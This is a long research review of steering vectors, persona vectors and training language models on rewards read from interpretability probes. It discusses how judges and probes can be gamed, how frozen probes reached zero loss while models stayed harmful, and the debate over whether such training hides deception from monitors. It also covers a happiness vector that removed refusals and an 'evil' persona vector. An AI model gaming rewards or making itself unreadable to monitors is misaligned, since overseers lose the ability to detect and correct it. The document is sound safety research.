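Similarity scores can be consistent but systematically wrong. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge whether pairs of maths solutions took the same approach, and its judgements matched the embedding similarities for 84% of pairs. The paper concludes that the embeddings rarely make different solutions look alike, but DeepSeek classed 23% of the high-similarity pairs as different. The test also gives little evidence about correctness, since two solutions can share an approach and differ by one wrong number.

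Generative judges can be more accurate when they have a reference. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human's. GPT-4o-mini improved from 27% to 73%. The sample is small, but both gains are large.

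The known exploits also differ. A model can raise an embedding score with related filler, with shared wording around a wrong detail, and possibly by mixing languages. It can raise a generative judge's score with length and repetition, and *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* cites findings that adding the word "Solution" or even a single colon can get a bad answer a high score. Because the weaknesses only partly overlap, a designer can train on the embedding score, which takes little compute, and have a generative judge inspect a sample of outputs every few hundred steps. This check is much less useful if the judge's verdicts also go into the reward.

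## Steering experiments: what changes when a concept vector is added

The experiments so far used an embedding to compute a score, then raised that score through training, search or selection. Steering experiments instead add a concept vector to a language model's activations and examine how its output changes.

### Building and adding a vector

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. One set concerns a preference for immediate rewards, and offers, for example, 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week as options A and B. Braun appended the letter of the impatient answer to one copy of the prompt and the letter of the patient answer to another, then recorded the activation at that letter in layer 13 of the model's 32 layers. The difference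 between the two activations is one sample of how the model represents impatience. The steering vector s is the average difference over 250 questions.

To test the vector, Braun leaves the answer blank on 500 new questions and replaces each activation a in layer 13 with a + λs, usually with λ = 1. The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

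m = logit(impatient answer) − logit(patient answer)

Steering counts as successful on a question if m rises. This test needs no judge, but it measures only the choice between two letters, and m can rise without changing the answer. For example, if m goes from −5 to −3, the model still picks the patient option.

### How often it works

On average across all 36 datasets, steering moved m in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions it moved m the wrong way, as Tan and colleagues had also found in 2024. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

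If a vector had no systematic effect, small random shifts would go the wrong way half the time, so a figure of 50% doesn't mean that steering backfired. Results for the six least steerable datasets were close to this pattern. In the six most steerable datasets, m rose by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by roughly 8 to 23.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, such as with explicit instructions or five worked examples. None was clearly better, and the share of shifts in the wrong direction stayed between 29% and 43%. The seven versions produced different vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. The failures therefore seem to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions that test it, than on the training prompts. The versions agreed much less on individual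 questions, where some pairs were negatively correlated.

### What predicts failure

Steering worked better on datasets where the 250 differences pointed in similar directions and where the activations for the two answers overlapped less along s.

Part of the first result is arithmetic. If every difference Δᵢ had length 1, the average cosine between the differences and s would equal the length of s:

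mean of cos(Δᵢ, s) = (mean of Δᵢ) · s/‖s‖ = ‖s‖

When the differences point in scattered directions, they partly cancel, which makes s shorter. Braun adds s without rescaling it, so a dataset with scattered differences gets a weaker push. But agreement among the differences also predicted the share of questions that move the wrong way, and that share should depend little on the length of s, at least for small pushes. So the direction of s probably matters as well as its length.

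Braun concludes that behaviours steer badly when a single direction approximates them poorly. Classifiers found directions that completely separated the two kinds of activation even in a dataset that steered badly, but this is no evidence that a better steering direction exists. Braun evaluated the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to fit them, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points, however one labels them.

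Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets. They measured steerability as the slope of m against the strength λ, and compared it with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (total variance of activations with the concept + total variance without it)

The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Longer vectors again have an advantage if the experimenter adds them without rescaling them.

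To find out why SNR works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from known directions, so they knew the concept's true direction. SNR closely tracked the cosine between s and that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and had little to do with how much the other directions overlapped. This supports the idea that steering fails when the average difference misses the concept's direction. But they built such a direction into the artificial data, and whether one exists is in doubt for the behaviours that steer badly.

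*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used a different predictor, the logit lens. It takes an activation from an earlier layer and turns it into token scores the same way the model does with its final activation. Billa measured accuracy as how often the right answer scored highest. Across 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, the best accuracy at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of the target answer. The rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 for continents and typically by less than 0.01 for concepts related to odd and even numbers.

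In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, steering at layer 22 of 26 could change "London" to "Paris". Steering near the middle of the network, as is usually advised, had no effect on factual answers, although a small network trained on activations from about that depth could recover most of the right answers in all five kinds of task Billa examined. Middle-layer steering did work for refusal in a small Llama model, where the activations for refusing and complying were already well separated.

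The closer an intervention is to the output, the more it resembles raising the score of one word directly. A vector that works only at layer 22 of 26 may represent the word "Paris" more than the city. Billa's predictor also worked only among closely matched prompt sets. Across five dissimilar tasks, such as arithmetic and analogies, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Using the logit lens to decide whether a model has a usable honesty direction would be risky.

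### Mean differences and sparse autoencoder features

A designer can steer with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of a mean difference. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) found that the better method depends on the task. Xie removed formatting instructions from prompts for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, then tried to restore the format by steering.

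| Format | Written instruction | Mean difference | Best SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON (a data format) | not reported | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| All lower case | 80.0% | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| All capitals | 70.1% | 65.5% | 81.6% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 80 to 90 prompts, so the small gap for lower case is weak evidence of a real difference. The other two gaps are large and go in opposite directions.

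The features' labels predicted their effects poorly. The best feature for capitals had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements, which often contain capitals. Another feature, labelled as JSON-related, never produced valid JSON.

Xie also built a mean-difference vector for mathematical reasoning from prompts with and without step-by-step examples. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B from 22% to 59%. But the steered model consistently began its answers with "First", and adding only that word to the start of the answer gave 58%. The best SAE feature gave 52%, about the same as starting the answer with "to". The "reasoning" vector may therefore do little more than choose the first word. On SVAMP, another set of maths problems, the mean-difference vector lowered accuracy from 65% to 56%, while the SAE feature raised it to 71%.

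### Side effects of named vectors

The happiness result from the first section comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which added a happiness vector to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a model Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. With the vector added, the model complied with 100% of 500 harmful instructions. The paper calls this a significant increase and compares it with psychological research in which people in a good mood were more likely to comply with requests.

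A simpler explanation is that cheerful text rarely contains refusals, so a vector that steers the model towards cheerful text also steers it away from refusing. It's also possible that adding any large enough vector disrupts the model's refusals. Adding random vectors of the same length would help tell these explanations apart.

The result about gender bias comes from Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic had earlier found a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and steering with it made the model talk about the bridge. The new study tested whether steering with features could also reduce social bias. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes how a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" was tested by having the model complete a sentence about asking a nurse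 a question. Without steering, the model gave several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". Steering with this feature also increased age bias, according to Hiramatsu and colleagues' summary of the study.

This side effect could arise because the feature's label describes only the texts that activate it, and the direction that detects a concept can differ from the direction that changes it. Badly matched contrasting prompts can't be the cause, because the feature wasn't built from contrasting prompts.

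A bias vector can also be too specific to the test it was tuned on. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues built a separate vector for each of eight kinds of social bias, such as age, gender and race, and tuned them on BBQ, a question-answering test. The average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, compared with 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias and 1% on StereoSet, two other bias tests. The vectors may partly represent BBQ's question format, although StereoSet could also measure a different kind of bias.

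### Whether behaviour can single out one vector

A vector can also contain parts that have no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour therefore can't show which vector represents a concept. For a small push of strength α along v, the output changes by approximately

change in logits ≈ α J v

where the matrix J (the Jacobian) holds the rate at which each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If the later layers ignore some vector v₀, then J v₀ = 0 and

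J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ then have the same effect on the output. Since v₀ can be any length, the two vectors can point in very different directions.

The algebra is correct if such a v₀ exists. But J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to have no effect on the later layers for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94% of the activation space consists of such directions, based on activations from 200 prompts. Their estimate counts directions along which the activations hardly vary, though, and later layers might still respond strongly to a push in one of those directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two kinds of direction coincide. The sample also limits the result, because if each prompt supplies one activation, 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 directions, even in a space of 4,096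 dimensions.

One study's main experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, including formality and sentiment. The researchers built a steering vector for each trait and made a second version by adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Classifiers scored the outputs from both versions, and the researchers compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The absolute value of d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 threshold under which they consider a difference negligible.

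The interpretation of this result depends on the length of v, which the paper doesn't report. If v has length 1, the addition turns v by 45°. If v has length 10, the addition turns v by 6°, and we would expect almost no change whether or not the later layers ignore the added vector.

A test in the paper's appendix does match the vectors' lengths, and its result is evidence against the claim that the later layers ignore 86 to 94% of the space. On Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by 44 to 113 units, depending on the trait. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them a further 41 to 118 units, or 85 to 105% as far as v had. On Llama, the perpendicular vector moved them 54 to 84% as far as v. If the later layers did ignore that much of the space, and v lay in the rest, adding a random vector of that length should move the logits only about a quarter to a third as far as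 v.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison from the same test. They divide the change caused by the perpendicular addition by the change caused by replacing v with a random vector of equal length. The ratio ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, but geometry alone would put it below 1. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moves v by ‖v‖, while replacing v with a random vector, which is almost perpendicular to it, moves it by about √2 ‖v‖. The expected ratio is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.71, even if the later layers respond to every part of the change. The Qwen ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Some of the Llama ratios were clearly lower, so the later layers of that model may respond less to the added vectors.

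A small Cohen's d also doesn't show that two vectors are equivalent. With 100 test prompts and independent scores, chance alone would give d an average size of about 0.11, and a comparison would usually miss a true difference of 0.2. It would help to know the effect of v itself in the same units, which none of the paper's tables includes. If v changed a trait by only d = 0.15, v would count as equivalent to no steering under the same threshold.

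In another test, the effect size d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the greater variance of the classifier scores for those traits, but greater variance increases the standard deviation, which makes d smaller.

They also compared two ways of finding the vector: the mean difference and the first principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most). The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but their effects differed by less than d = 0.27. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so −0.54 could just as well have been +0.54. Two random vectors in these spaces typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so the methods usually found partly the same direction. If vectors pointing in partly opposite directions did have the same effect on sentiment, the simplest explanation would be that neither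 had much effect.

Braun's seven prompt types are better evidence that different vectors can have similar effects, since the vector from each type had a positive effect on average. But the vectors helped on different questions, so they weren't equivalent in Venkatesh and Kurapath's sense, which requires identical outputs on every prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath grant that steering works, and limit their conclusion to what the vectors represent. For someone who only wants to control behaviour, an ignored component is harmless. It matters if the same vector also serves to read activations, because

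a · (v + v₀) = a · v + a · v₀

and the last term can vary from one activation to the next. Two vectors with identical effects on behaviour can then give different readings of the same activation.

### Persona vectors in games

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, and used them to detect and change traits such as sycophancy and evil. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B and tested them in games from economics.

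For altruism, they had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under prompts that encouraged or discouraged it. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers from 0 to 100, and the team kept pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. The persona vector x is the average difference between the paired answers' activations at layer 20. They then measured the projection of the model's activation onto x, GPT-4.1-mini's rating of the response, and the model's choice, such as how many dollars it gave away.

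When Sun and Zhang changed only the prompt, the projection and the rating moved together. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both, but prompts that encouraged selfishness gave much the same results as no prompt. Either the model was already selfish by default, or the vector doesn't represent selfishness as the opposite of altruism.

Adding βx to an activation automatically raises its projection onto x by β‖x‖², so the projection is no longer an independent check under steering. The informative comparison is between the model's rating and its choice. Steering changed both in the Dictator Game, where the model divides $100 between itself and another player. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3.

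In other games, the altruism ratings matched the payments less closely. In the Apology Game, where the model decides how much to pay someone it has harmed, the altruism rating tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, but the payment rose by only half. Steering strongly against altruism, below β = −2, made the model offer more money in two games, although the ratings showed this less clearly.

The forgiveness vector produced the clearest conflict, raising the forgiveness rating in every game but making the model's choices less forgiving in several. One was a Trust Game in which the other player had already betrayed the model. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the other player and focus on what it could gain by investing. At high steering strengths, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and cautiously sent about $30.

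The way Sun and Zhang built the vectors may explain part of this. They selected the training answers by GPT-4.1-mini's ratings, so the forgiveness vector points towards text that GPT-4.1-mini rates as forgiving. GPT-4.1-mini also rated the games, so a higher rating is weak evidence that the model became more forgiving. The definition of forgiveness they used also mentions restoring trust after it has been broken, so a vector built from it could simply make the model write more about broken trust.

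Altruism involved more than one direction. A separate vector for expecting altruism from others changed the model's predictions of the other player's behaviour more than the original altruism vector did. At extreme steering strengths, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or made choices that didn't match its stated reasons. All these results come from one fairly small model.

### Traits that models express or resist

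*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies persona vectors to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A judge model rated each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. The team called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with steering. A trait that scored below 70 without steering was steerable if it gained at least 10 points, and intractable if it gained less or if the team couldn't build a usable vector.

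| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to patients (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Teaching young children (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The natural traits were mostly desirable in an assistant. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the 17 patient-related traits desirable. The seven included all six traits that were natural in both models. Steering had the largest effects on exaggerated or unwanted traits, such as hyperbole, sycophancy and hallucination.

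The rating scale limits what the results can show about traits in the natural category, because a trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, however good the vector is. Steering away from these traits would show whether their vectors control them, but the audit used only positive strengths. It also didn't test random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the model in general. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the audited models, though its ratings of three traits in another model followed a pattern similar to GPT-4.1-mini's.

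Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. Both traits remained strong in 64 pairs, and one dominated the other in 67. In the remaining 40, both fell by more than 20 points from what each had reached alone, even though all 40 pairs combined two steerable traits. These losses suggest that the vectors change more than their own traits, but the model may also have failed because both vectors were at maximum strength, which made the combined push larger.

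For the "evil" trait, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples that the method needs, so the team built the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model that would write them. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average evil rating to 62 out of 100. The standard deviation was 44, which means that most responses scored close to 0 or 100. When the model still refused, its written reasoning often began to move towards harmful content and then returned to its safety policy.

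## Language models trained on readings of internal features

A steering vector, such as a persona vector, affects a model only while someone adds it to the model's activations. Training on a probe's readings changes the model's weights, so the effect can remain after the probe is removed. This training also brings back optimisation pressure.

### From a reading to a reward

A linear probe computes a score, q(a) = w · a + k, from a model's activations a. To use this score as a reward, a developer has the model write a text, records the activations for that text, and rewards the model when q is high. The last layer of a reward model does the same calculation, but its activations come from a network that normally stays fixed, while a probe can use activations from the network being trained.

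This splits the problem in two. Let a₀(y) be the original network's activation for a text y, and a₁(y) the trained network's. If training changes the model's answer from y₀ to y₁, the score changes by the sum of two effects:

text effect = q(a₀(y₁)) − q(a₀(y₀))

network effect = q(a₁(y₁)) − q(a₀(y₁))

The text effect can be positive because the answer improved, or because the probe would have scored the new answer too highly even before training. The network effect compares two readings of the same text. It can be positive even if the text is no better than before, because the developer fitted w to activations that the network no longer produces.

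Testing a probe before training gives some information about the text effect but none about the network effect. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

One way to remove the network effect is to put the probe on a separate model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, to grade another model's answers. It reports that a linear probe needed few labels, with a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) of 0.805 with 100 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network added at most 0.006.

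### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in long factual answers by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the labels by extracting about 5 million checkable claims from Gemma's answers and looking them up on the web. It checked each claim twice, and the team kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. About 65% of the claims were supported, 23% were unsupported, and the rest were undecided. Gemma then received each unsupported claim and had to maintain, retract or correct it. Gemini judged that only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

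The team trained four probes on these labels:

- The localisation probe finds where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is unsupported.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixed the claim.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdrew the actual error.

None of them is a single direction. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer. The others use attention, which gives some tokens more weight than others. Leaving out a normalisation step and a constant, such a probe computes

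score = Σₕ Σₜ αₕₜ (uₕ · aₜ)

where aₜ is the activation at token t, uₕ is the direction that attention head h reads, and αₕₜ is the weight that this head gives to the token. The correction probe has 32 heads, so it combines readings along many directions, and the weights depend on the text.

During reinforcement learning, Gemma writes an answer, and the localisation and classification probes flag suspicious claims. Gemma then tries 32 times to handle each flagged claim. The correction or retraction probe scores these attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

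The model being trained writes text, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes it, and the reward probes read the copy's activations. The network effect is therefore zero, and the model being trained can raise its reward only by writing different text. The frozen copy and its probes act as a fixed reward model, and any errors they make in judging text remain.

### What the reward contains besides the probe

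The probes measure only whether an attempt dealt with the error, so Prasad and colleagues had the frozen Gemma check other qualities by answering questions about each attempt. Attempts that were unreadable, badly formatted or too long earned −0.2. Vague attempts earned 0, as did those that mentioned the correction exercise or did something other than what they announced. For the remaining attempts, with p as the probe's probability of success, the rewards were

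correction: p

retraction: 0.65 × (p − λ)

The team limited p and p − λ to between 0.1 and 0.95. They also capped corrections at 0.65 if they failed a stricter test of specificity. The number λ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of attempts and falls when they make up less. Even at λ = 0, a retraction can earn at most 0.62, so a specific correction that the probe rates 70% likely to be right earns more than the most convincing retraction.

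The results suggest that this adjustment mattered. After 60 training steps, Gemma correctly retracted about 50% of the errors that the probes had caught but fixed under 3%, fewer than before training. By step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%. The total had hardly changed, so the later training mostly replaced retractions with corrections. Corrections are more useful to a reader, but the probes alone didn't specify a preference for them.

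Another penalty discouraged Gemma from moving away from a reference model. The team replaced the reference with the current Gemma every 192 steps, so over the 360 steps this penalty limited how fast Gemma changed more than how much it changed in total.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% fall in hallucinations for the trained model together with its probes, which keep running as it writes. When the probes flag a claim, the system generates 32 attempts, uses the reward probes to choose one, and inserts it into the answer. The table gives averages over three runs, and Gemini again judged the claims.

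| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Contribution to the 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained Gemma, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, not counting claims that the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points remain if someone uses the trained model without the probes. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the 10 points don't come from saying less. The 35 points come from Gemma making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after a correction is inserted. These answers contained about 59 claims each, and the smaller number of claims explains only a small part of the drop.

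Much of this effect doesn't require training on probe rewards. With the same flagging and inserted corrections, the original Gemma already had 31% fewer hallucinations. Training raised the reduction to about 57%, and choosing the best of 32 attempts added a little more. The evidence for the probe reward itself is therefore a gain of roughly 25 points, which is still large. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to fit the reward probes achieved a reduction of only 39% in one run.

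In about 3% of answers, an inserted correction was mistaken and disrupted the rest of the answer. In one case, Gemma wrote that it had never heard of the legal case it was describing, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

Training also made Gemma less likely to keep true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. It kept 29 to 43% of them before training and almost none afterward. This happened because the published reward rules reward corrections and retractions but list no reward for keeping a claim. As a result, Gemma wrongly changed or retracted about 0.9 true claims per answer, which the 13 points take into account. Better probes for corrections and retractions wouldn't solve this, because the reward for keeping a claim would still be missing.

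### Whether Gemma exploited the probes

In discussing reward hacking, Prasad and colleagues argue that a large reward model can fit limited data in many wrong ways, whereas a simple probe on features the model already has leaves fewer. They acknowledge the common worry that a model will learn to satisfy a probe without improving. They conclude that, in their experiment, learning the intended behaviour was easier than gaming the probe, and they credit the frozen copy and the checks on the text. They add that more optimisation might change this.

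The results mostly support them. Gemini's grades improved along with the reward, even though those grades weren't part of the reward. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so training could also have exploited errors that Gemini and the probes share. The team checked over 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. In comparisons of whole answers, Gemini chose the trained model's over the original's 50.9% of the time, which shows no clear preference, and most standard benchmark scores hardly changed.

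The probes also scored attempts better than Gemma itself did. When the original Gemma made 256 attempts at each claim, choosing among them by probe score resolved about 34% of the errors caught, compared with 22% when choosing by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made hallucinations more common. These results suggest that the activations contain information that Gemma doesn't use when asked directly. However, the comparison is uneven because the reward probes were trained on more than 600,000 graded attempts, while the Gemma judge had only a prompt.

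Cost was the other advantage. Prasad and colleagues estimate that their reward calculations cost $3,818 over 300 steps, compared with at least $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The lower figure excludes the labels for the probes. If each labeling request used one search at the same price, the labels would add roughly $58,000, and the probes would still be much cheaper.

After training, the team tested whether the reward probes still needed the frozen copy. The probes selected equally good attempts when run on the trained Gemma's own activations, with about 55% of caught errors resolved either way. This simplifies deployment, but it doesn't show that running the probes on the trained model would have been safe during training, because no reward had depended on that model's activations.

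A probe may also keep working only because the network has barely changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary run on models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the original models, and a safety probe worked almost exactly as before. The paper draws no conclusions about reinforcement learning from this, because models that have changed so little can't be used to test whether a probe survives change.

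### Frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, uses the riskier method of applying the probe to the model being trained. It adjusts the model's weights by following the gradient of the probe's score instead of using reinforcement learning.

The team trained two models to be less harmful. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no safety mechanism, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. With positive scores meaning "harmful", the training loss was

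average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(a)) + β × KL

where zₖ is the score of probe k and the KL term penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary requests. A token adds nothing to the probe loss once all its scores are at or below −1. This asks for activations anywhere in a region that the probes class as safe, and avoids pushing them ever further along one direction.

In one version, the team kept the probe frozen throughout. In another, they continued training it from its previous weights after every change to the model. In a third, they discarded it after each change and fitted a new one. Both kinds of refitting used the same labelled answers, processed by the current model, so the probe's direction could move even though the examples stayed the same. In some runs it moved by up to about 90°, at which point the original direction for harmfulness was roughly perpendicular to the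 one that best separated the same examples.

The team also compared linear probes with probes that first pass the activation through a non-linear layer, and compared using a single probe with using 16 that must all give a safe reading. In the table, harmfulness is the average StrongREJECT score on 40 dangerous requests, where 0 is a useless answer and 1 is a fully helpful one. Readability is the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted after training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless answers.

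| Probes used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Readability, Mistral | Readability, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear, continually updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One linear, new each time | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
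| 16 non-linear, continually updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear, new each time | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models stayed harmful. Refitting the probes made by far the largest difference. The 16 non-linear probes did better than the single linear one when the team updated them continually, but worse on Llama when the team fitted new ones each time. Varying the number of non-linear probes from 1 to 64 on Mistral made little difference. These results strongly support refitting but give only weak evidence that more complex probes help.

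To make a model more honest, the team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with continually updated probes. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with single linear probes, 70% with groups of 16 non-linear probes, and 75% with groups of linear probes. Grouping seems to matter more than non-linearity here. But the team used the same 100 prompts to choose the best saved version of each model, which inflates the scores somewhat. The overall improvement is probably real, but the differences of 5 to 7 points between methods could be due to chance.

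### Safer answers that nobody asked for

The probe loss defines what the model should avoid but not what it should write instead. The selected harmlessness models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Some answers redirected the request, as when Llama answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Others looked helpful but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were repetitive or broken text. The models kept at least 95% of their average score on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions, so the damage was mostly confined to harmful requests.

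The models also refused 6% or less of harmless requests, but this is less reassuring because they seldom refused requests of any kind. Counting refusals can also miss harmless questions that get broken or evasive answers.

The team found no similar breakdown into broken text in the honesty results. When asked to argue that the T. rex never existed, the original Qwen invented whistleblowers, while the trained version objected to the premise and gave the fossil evidence.

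Further fine-tuning largely undid the harmlessness training. The Llama model trained with 16 updated probes had a harmfulness score of 0.09, which rose to 0.83 after fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The original, safety-trained Llama scored only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

### The dispute over training on interpretability

Some researchers think developers should never train on such signals. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known statements of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train only on a model's final output, because developers need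 interpretability tools to find out when the model misbehaves.

The argument against training on activations is similar to the argument for keeping test data out of training. A developer who trains only on a model's answers can still use its activations as a separate check. If the developer trains on the activations too and a probe then finds no deception, the developer can't tell from the probe whether the deception is gone or the probe has stopped detecting it.

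Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, accepts that this is the strongest concern but opposes a taboo on the research. All training optimises some stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow outputs as stand-ins but forbid activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is being watched. Interpretability includes many tools, so damage to one kind of probe might leave others intact. Nanda also doubts that current lie detectors are reliable enough to serve as the final check that critics want to protect.

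Critics in the comments on the essay worry that developers will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides problems. They think developers should adopt a method only after someone has shown that it doesn't. This is a reasonable objection to deployment, but it also makes the research more valuable, since someone has to find out which methods hide problems.

Goodfire's *intentional design* proposes using interpretability during training to predict what a model will learn from each piece of data, and then intervening to change what it learns. A reward from a probe is only one way to intervene.

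Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models as developers now train them, but sees a possible exception in how human compassion works. In Byrnes's account, the brain's reward system responds to the belief that a friend is suffering, but a separate process updates beliefs, so the reward doesn't directly distort the beliefs it depends on. The frozen copy in *Features as Rewards* provides a similar separation, since the reward never changes the network the probes read. Byrnes adds that a reward can still reinforce undetected misbehaviour that happens by chance, and a frozen copy doesn't prevent that either.

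Nanda worries more about refitted probes than frozen ones. A developer can probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, but repeated refitting pushes the model to become hard to probe at all. The Zurich and Tübingen results confirm that new probes work after training against a frozen one, but give little support to the worry about refitting. New linear probes detected harmfulness almost as well after training as before, and the AUROC for dishonesty stayed at 0.98 to 0.99. The one sign of what Nanda fears was that harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers when the team fitted a new probe after every step.

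This is good evidence against the claim that training on a probe must make the same property unreadable, but weaker evidence that monitoring remains safe. The harmlessness training lasted only 50 steps and the honesty training 30. The main readability test also used labelled answers from existing datasets, so it shows that the trained model still represents harm or dishonesty in text it processes. It does not show whether a probe would catch the model's own remaining lies, which a developer needs to know. On the MASK data, where honesty had improved, a probe fitted to other examples of lying reached an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

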